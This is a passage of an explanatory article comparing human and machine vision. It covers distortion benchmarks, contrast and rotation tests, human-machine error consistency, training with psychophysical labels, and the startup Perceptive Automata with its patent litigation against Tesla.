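The models in all these experiments date from 2019 or earlier. Since then, developers have moved from curated photographs to enormous collections scraped from the web, which contain many blurred, noisy and badly compressed pictures. Large vision models lost little accuracy even at the stronger levels of ImageNet-C, an older test that adds blur, noise and similar damage to photographs. But Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that a model that now tolerates blur may have seen a lot of it in training.

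Li and colleagues therefore invented six distortions too artificial to be common online. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers the object with unrelated image patches. They applied each distortion at five strengths and gave the distorted pictures to 58 vision models, as well as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general models that accept text and images. In the laboratory, 19 people completed 11,400 trials with the same 16 categories, looking at each picture for up to 2.5 seconds.

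The best models matched or beat the best people. The models were well ahead when patches or geometric shapes covered the object and when a checkerboard of light and dark lay over it. The two were close on the other three distortions, one of which breaks the picture into bent vertical lines. People beat every model on the strongest version of that distortion, and they did better than most of the 58 models on mosaics.

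Training on the distortions helped here, as training on blur had in the 2016 experiments. After Li and colleagues trained one large model on the six distortions, its accuracy on the vertical lines rose from 51.2% to 93.6%. The failures under blur and noise seen in earlier tests were not a permanent limit on machine vision.

### Faint patterns and new viewpoints

Results for low contrast are more mixed. In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) showed eight small open models patches of faint noise and asked whether each patch contained a pattern. They varied the contrast, fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of "yes" answers, and took the contrast where the curve reached 50% as the threshold. They repeated this for coarse and fine patterns to find which sizes of detail each model detects best.

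One model's sensitivity followed the human pattern across sizes fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.86, but its overall level was far from the human one. The model nearest to people in overall level had a correlation of only 0.54. Rewording the question also changed the answers, sometimes considerably, which is the kind of bias a forced choice is meant to remove.

Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*, avoided the wording problem by comparing the internal responses of 45 image-processing networks to pairs of patterns. They too found little agreement with people on barely visible patterns. The networks, especially DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, matched people much better on how one strong pattern hides another.

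Rotated objects remain difficult for most models. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and Perin, 2024) found that most leading models of the time did badly, with Gemini as the exception, while people did well. When people saw the images only briefly, their accuracy fell to the level of the networks. PsyPhy's 50-millisecond exposures may therefore have understated how well people recognize rotated objects.

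*4MT-VLM* (Frey, 2026) describes a more demanding test. The model sees a computer-generated landscape and must identify it among four landscapes, all viewed from the same new direction and with their surface appearance changed. Chance accuracy is 25%.

| | Original viewpoint | Rotated by 45° or more |
|---|---|---|
| Human observer | 100% | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 31% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 90% | 19% |
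| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65% | 39% |

When Frey replaced the wrong answers with landscapes whose layouts differed more from the right one, Gemini's accuracy on rotated scenes rose to 85% and GPT's to 55%. These two models evidently represent the layout, but only coarsely. The human figures come from a single observer, and recognising a place from a new direction is a different skill from naming a tilted chair, so the results don't show that the rotation failures found with PsyPhy persist unchanged in these models.

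*Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) tests models on objects and finds a similar split. Nine open models averaged 84.2% accuracy at telling whether an object had turned. When asked whether it had turned by more or less than 90 degrees, they averaged 37.1%, barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing, while people scored 93.3%.

### Right answers and human mistakes

Two equally accurate observers can fail on different pictures. Error consistency, written $\kappa$, compares how often they agree, meaning both are right or both are wrong, with how often they would agree by chance. If each is right on 90% of pictures, they would agree on $0.9^2+0.1^2=82\%$ by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, then $\kappa=(0.91-0.82)/(1-0.82)=0.5$.

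In the LAION-C experiments, $\kappa$ between people and models ranged from 0 to 0.4, no higher than for older networks. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) reanalysed earlier experiments and grouped distortions by how much they lowered human accuracy. This puts moderate blur and moderate noise on a common scale, which PsyPhy's areas under the curve could not do. Models trained on pictures with captions made the most human-like errors, but none matched people's errors nearly as closely as people matched each other's.

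The models in that study were fairly old by 2026. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on naming objects from 80 black silhouettes. Thirty-four were more accurate than the ten people whose answers served as the reference. Pairs of those people had an average $\kappa$ of 0.489, and four of those 34 models reached or passed that figure, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. With so few pictures, the four models are better described as matching the human average than as exceeding it.

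The other 30 models that beat human accuracy did not reach the human level of agreement. Models that grouped objects as people do were often unremarkable at grouping colours, so a model's likeness to human vision on one task was a poor guide to its likeness on another.

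## Human measurements in training and the company Perceptive Automata

Scheirer and his colleagues used psychophysics to train a model before they used it to test trained models. An ordinary training label records only what a picture contains, so a sharp portrait and a half-hidden face in shadow both get the label "face". In *Perceptual Annotation* (2014), Scheirer, Anthony and colleagues also labelled some of the pictures with how often people recognised them or how quickly people answered.

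They compared this to teaching a newcomer American accents. A teacher would begin with the difference between Northern and Southern speech and leave the differences between Brooklyn neighbourhoods until much later. Conventional training doesn't account for difficulty, and may even include pictures that people can't make out.

### Measuring how people find faces

The measurements came from TestMyBrain, a website where volunteers take psychological tests, partly out of curiosity about their own abilities. In "Face in the Branches", volunteers saw three pictures side by side for 450 or 900 milliseconds and pressed a key to say which one contained a face. Most of the face was covered, and the background was either random noise or a texture made by scrambling the details of faces.

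On the noise backgrounds, people detected faces almost perfectly with only 40% of the face visible. Two commercial detectors, Google's Picasa and face.com, found almost no faces at levels of visibility where people found nearly all of them. Picasa had detected all 50 faces before the experimenters covered them, so the covering caused its failures.

The comparison still favoured people somewhat. A volunteer knew that one of the three pictures contained a face and only had to pick the likeliest. The detectors had to decide whether a face was present, and a program tuned to avoid false alarms rejects a face detected with only moderate confidence. Scheirer and colleagues rescaled the human scores so that guessing counted as zero, but this doesn't remove the advantage of comparing three pictures.

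The second test, "Fast Face Finder", used ordinary photographs. Volunteers saw a greyscale crop for 50 milliseconds, then pressed one key for "face" or another for "no face". Picasa had missed all the faces used in the test. In seven and a half weeks, 3,250 people gave 337,932 answers about 4,255 pictures, or about 79 per picture.

This test asks whether a face is present, so the results are affected by any tendency to favour "yes" or "no", a bias that a forced choice removes. Two-thirds of the trials had no face, so someone who always answered "no" would be right 67% of the time. Cautious volunteers, who answer "no" when unsure, make every face seem harder to recognise than it is and every picture without a face seem easier, and these distortions carry over into the labels.

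### The human-weighted loss

The model was a support vector machine, a type of classifier that draws a boundary between two classes, here faces and everything else. Each training picture has a margin $z$, which is positive if the picture lies on the correct side of the boundary and grows with its distance from it. The usual penalty, called hinge loss, is $\max(0,\,1-z)$. A picture escapes it only by being on the correct side with a margin of at least 1. The human-weighted loss adds a cost $c$, taken from the human measurements:

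$$\phi(z)=\begin{cases}(1-z)+c & \text{if } z<1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If a picture has a margin of 0.4 and 80% of volunteers classified it correctly, so that $c=0.8$, the hinge loss is 0.6 and the human-weighted loss is 1.4. If only half of the volunteers had been right, the human-weighted loss would be 1.1. The same shortfall in margin therefore produces a larger loss on a picture that people find easier.

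The extra penalty is the same at every margin below 1. Raising the picture's margin from 0.4 to 0.5 reduces the total penalty by 0.1 under either loss, so a training method that only followed the local slope would ignore $c$. The human data can affect training only through the sudden drop at $z=1$, where the extra penalty disappears. That drop also makes the problem non-convex, so the training program may settle on a solution that isn't the best one. Scheirer and colleagues defend this as consistent with biology and report that training took no longer than usual, but they don't explain how their program handled the drop.

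They tested the method on FDDB, then the most current benchmark for finding faces in unposed photographs, with 2,845 images and 5,171 faces. They trained each classifier on 200 patches of FDDB images and 100 pictures with psychophysical labels. Replacing hinge loss with the human-weighted loss raised accuracy in every configuration with the same training pictures. The article shows the gains as curves but doesn't summarize them in a single number.

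Scheirer and colleagues then built a complete face detector. An older program, Viola-Jones, proposed many possible faces, and the new classifier rejected the false ones. With visual features modelled on the early stages of biological vision, this detector beat all earlier published results on FDDB. Part of its lead presumably came from the extra filtering stage, but a version with hinge loss did worse, so the change of loss also contributed.

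It is less certain that the pattern of human answers contributed. The new loss gave extra weight to the pictures with psychophysical labels as a group, while the cost for the FDDB patches stayed at zero. Giving every labelled picture a cost of 0.8, or shuffling the human costs at random among the pictures, might have worked just as well. The article mentions a constant cost as an option but reports neither comparison.

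Another of its results adds to the doubt. Accuracy and reaction time improved the classifier about equally, yet they rank pictures in roughly opposite orders, since people respond to easy pictures more accurately and quickly. If the experimenters used the times directly as penalties, as the formula suggests, then the version trained with accuracy penalized errors most on easy pictures, while the version trained with reaction time penalized them most on hard ones.

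Fong, Scheirer and Cox (2017) also used fMRI scans, which record activity in different parts of the brain, to weight a learning algorithm's training.

### Reaction times as labels for neural networks

In their 2024 article, Dulay and colleagues applied the idea to a deep network that identifies handwritten characters. They took 100 characters from Omniglot, a collection of many scripts that most participants would not know, and used a generative network to produce extra examples. Participants on Mechanical Turk saw two pictures and said whether they showed the same character.

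Each of the four experiments had 1,000 participants, who each did 100 trials. In the first, participants answered with a mouse. In the second, participants saw the same pictures but answered with two keys and were told to be quick and accurate. The third added five levels of blur to one picture of each pair, and the fourth added five levels of noise. The blur and noise kept the task from being so easy that everyone scored near 100%, which would have left no differences in difficulty to learn from.

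The researchers then trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, with a loss that depended on the human measurements. Whenever the network misclassified a picture, they multiplied its usual loss by a scaling factor and by

$$z_i = m - r_i,$$

where $r_i$ is the picture's average reaction time and $m$ is the longest one. (This $z$ has nothing to do with the margin in the 2014 study.) Suppose the times run from 0 to 1. A picture with a time of 0.2 gets a weight of 0.8, and one with a time of 0.9 gets 0.1. If the usual loss is the same for both, an error on the first costs eight times as much.

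Reaction times improved the network's accuracy in all four experiments, by 1.1 percentage points in the first and by as much as 8 in the others. Mouse clicks give unreliable reaction times, so the small gain in the first experiment is what we would expect if real timing information was helping. But each pair had only three to five answers, and each picture took its label from its most difficult pair, so one distracted participant could make an easy character look hard.

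Accuracy labels rarely helped much, which may be partly because of the formula. When $r_i$ is accuracy instead of time, a picture that 95% of people get right has a weight of 0.05 (with $m=1$), and one that 50% get right has a weight of 0.5. The formula therefore penalizes errors on hard pictures most, although according to the article, errors on easy ones should carry the larger penalty. If Dulay and colleagues used the formula as printed, their two kinds of label tested opposite strategies. They caution that "there is no guarantee that this will generalize to all tasks".

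Scheirer co-wrote two other studies that used reaction times in this way. *Measuring Human Perception to Improve Handwritten Document Transcription* (2019) found that using reaction times lowered all but one of the average error rates in systems without the language models that other transcription software uses to correct unlikely words. *Measuring Human Perception to Improve Open Set Recognition* (2022) collected over 200,000 reaction times to help networks detect objects outside the classes they were trained to identify, and reports outperforming ten other methods on multiple metrics.

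### Judging what a pedestrian intends

Perceptive Automata applied human measurements to driving, where the right label is much harder to define. A driver who approaches someone at the kerb needs to know whether that person means to cross and has seen the car. According to Techweek (2018), Anthony filmed an intersection in early 2016 and counted over 50 subtle exchanges between road users in a 30-second segment. In one, a scooter rider moved back to show a driver that there was room to turn.

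Perceptive Automata asked people to judge what pedestrians intended, because a photograph can't establish this. What a pedestrian did next doesn't always reveal it either, since a person who wanted to cross may have stayed on the kerb because the car didn't slow down. By 2018 the company had recruited hundreds of people of different ages and driving experience to look at thousands of clips or images of street life, according to Insurance Journal's *It's Not Easy to Teach Robot Drivers to Think Like Humans* (2018).

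Ex Parte's *Perceptive Automata LLC v. Tesla Inc*, an automated summary of a later lawsuit, describes the method in the company's patents. Many observers answer a question about a road user's state of mind. A computer summarises their answers with statistics such as the average and variance, and a model learns to predict those statistics for new scenes.

A hundred observers might rate, from 0 to 1, how strongly a woman at the kerb wants to cross. If they all answer 0.5, they agree that she is undecided. If half answer 0 and half answer 1, the average is still 0.5, but they are reading her behaviour in opposite ways. The variance of the ratings shows this difference, which a yes-or-no label would hide. One of the patents describes a car that adjusts how much distance it keeps according to the uncertainty of a prediction.

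The company also perturbed the videos to make them harder to see, then tracked the observers' eye movements and hesitation, according to The Drive's *This Company is Working to Make Autonomous Cars Safer for Pedestrians*. If people took longer to answer when they couldn't see a pedestrian's head properly, the head was probably giving them useful information.

Road-scene labels record only what observers believe, so a model that predicts those beliefs perfectly will repeat the observers' mistakes. The face labels did not have this weakness, because the experimenters in 2014 knew which pictures contained faces and could tell when a volunteer was wrong. A convincing test would compare the model's predictions with what pedestrians went on to do, and with the predictions of a simpler program that only extrapolates their movement. The press coverage of the company offers no such comparison, and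 neither Techweek's profile nor Xconomy's *Perceptive Automata Uses Neuroscience to Help AVs Predict Intent* gives an error rate.

### The founders and their research

Techweek lists five co-founders: Sid Misra, the chief executive; Anthony, the chief technology officer; Avery Faller, an engineer; and Cox and Scheirer, who stayed in academia and advised the company. *System and method of predicting human interaction with vehicles* (Anthony, Misra and Faller, 2019), one of the company's early patents, names neither advisor as an inventor. Sources disagree about when the company began: 2014 according to The Harvard Crimson, 2015 according to *Perceptive Automata shuts down after funding dries up* (Crowe, 2022), and 2016 according to Xconomy.

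Anthony was at the company while co-writing the PsyPhy and face recognition papers. The company trained models on human judgements, so it stood to gain from evidence that ordinary networks fall short of people, and Techweek's profile uses both papers to explain its approach. This commercial interest doesn't make the findings wrong, but it is a reason to give more weight to results that other laboratories have reproduced, such as the weakness to blur, which Dodge and Karam found independently.

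Both papers also acknowledge small-business grants from the National Science Foundation, which the agency awards to companies. Techweek reported that Perceptive Automata had received about $1 million in grants by 2018, but didn't name the funder. The company may well have received the grants named in the papers, but this is unconfirmed.

### Trials and closure

The company raised about $20 million in total, $16 million of it in a 2018 round whose investors included Hyundai and Toyota's venture fund. Its product, State of Mind AI, used data from a vehicle's sensors about people's posture, head movements and eye contact to estimate their intention and awareness in real time.

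*Trucks with INTUITION* (Blanco, 2019) describes a project with Volvo Trucks to demonstrate that the technology could tell when pedestrians would cross. Xconomy reported the same year that carmakers and other transport companies in Europe and Japan had begun testing the models, and that Misra expected the technology to be in driver-assistance systems by 2024. These reports show that the industry was interested, but not how accurate the predictions were.

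Perceptive Automata closed in 2022 after failing to raise a Series B, the next major round of venture funding. Anthony explained the failure on episode *#257* of the podcast The Autonocast, in an account that Crowe quotes. He said the company missed the targets that investors look for, partly because developers of self-driving cars wanted to solve the problem themselves and their prediction teams saw the startup as a competitor. He conceded that someone at one of those developers might say instead that the company hadn't provided enough value.

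Crowe points out that Waymo and Cruise, two leading developers, had long used their own models to predict behaviour. That supports Anthony's explanation, but it also suggests the two companies didn't think they needed the startup's method. The closure shows that Perceptive Automata couldn't win enough business to satisfy investors. Without published accuracy figures, the closure is weak evidence about whether training on human judgements works, since a startup with a good product can fail if its customers prefer to build their own.

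Some researchers in the self-driving industry stayed interested in psychophysics. Sonia Poltoratski and Till Hartmann, who helped write the 2024 character study, worked at Zoox, which is developing robotaxis. The study didn't involve driving and isn't evidence that Zoox trains its vehicles this way.

### The patents after 2022

When the company closed, its last chief executive, Bruce Reading, tried to sell its intellectual property. IPqwery's *Perceptive Automata LLC* now lists a company of that name as the owner of the patents. GreyB's *System And Method Of Predicting Human Interaction With Vehicles* lists another firm, Piccadilly Patent Funding, as "security holder" on one of the patents, which suggests the patent served as collateral. It is unclear who owns the LLC or what it paid.

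Perceptive Automata LLC sued Tesla in Texas on 23 July 2025, according to Law360's *Perceptive Automata LLC v. Tesla, Inc* (2025). The company alleges that Tesla's Full Self-Driving software infringes five patents because more than 1,000 Tesla employees label video in ways that describe road users' states of mind. One label it cites is "stopped_traffic", which Tesla could argue describes a car's situation rather than anyone's state of mind.

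On 29 December 2025, the LLC filed a second suit over the same patents in another Texas court, according to Ex Parte. It dropped the first suit on 5 January 2026 but kept the right to refile it, according to Patsnap's *Perceptive Automata vs. Tesla*.

Tesla has asked the US patent office to cancel the patents. GreyB's *Perceptive Automata competitive analysis* showed in August 2026 that the office had opened trials on all five challenges, which it does when a challenger has a reasonable chance of winning on at least one claim.

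Tesla's evidence includes an earlier patent application, known as "Cox", which proposed training models on measurements from crowds of people and suggested driverless cars as a use, according to Ex Parte's *Tesla Inc v. Perceptive Automata LLC*. The measurements included response times and accuracy, and the application shares an inventor with one of the disputed patents, according to Ex Parte's summary of another challenge. "Cox" is probably the international counterpart of a Harvard patent on the human-weighted loss, *Systems and methods for machine learning enhanced by human measurements* (Anthony, Cox and colleagues, 2018), whose four inventors include Scheirer. If so, Tesla is using the founders' face detection research to argue that their company's later idea was obvious.
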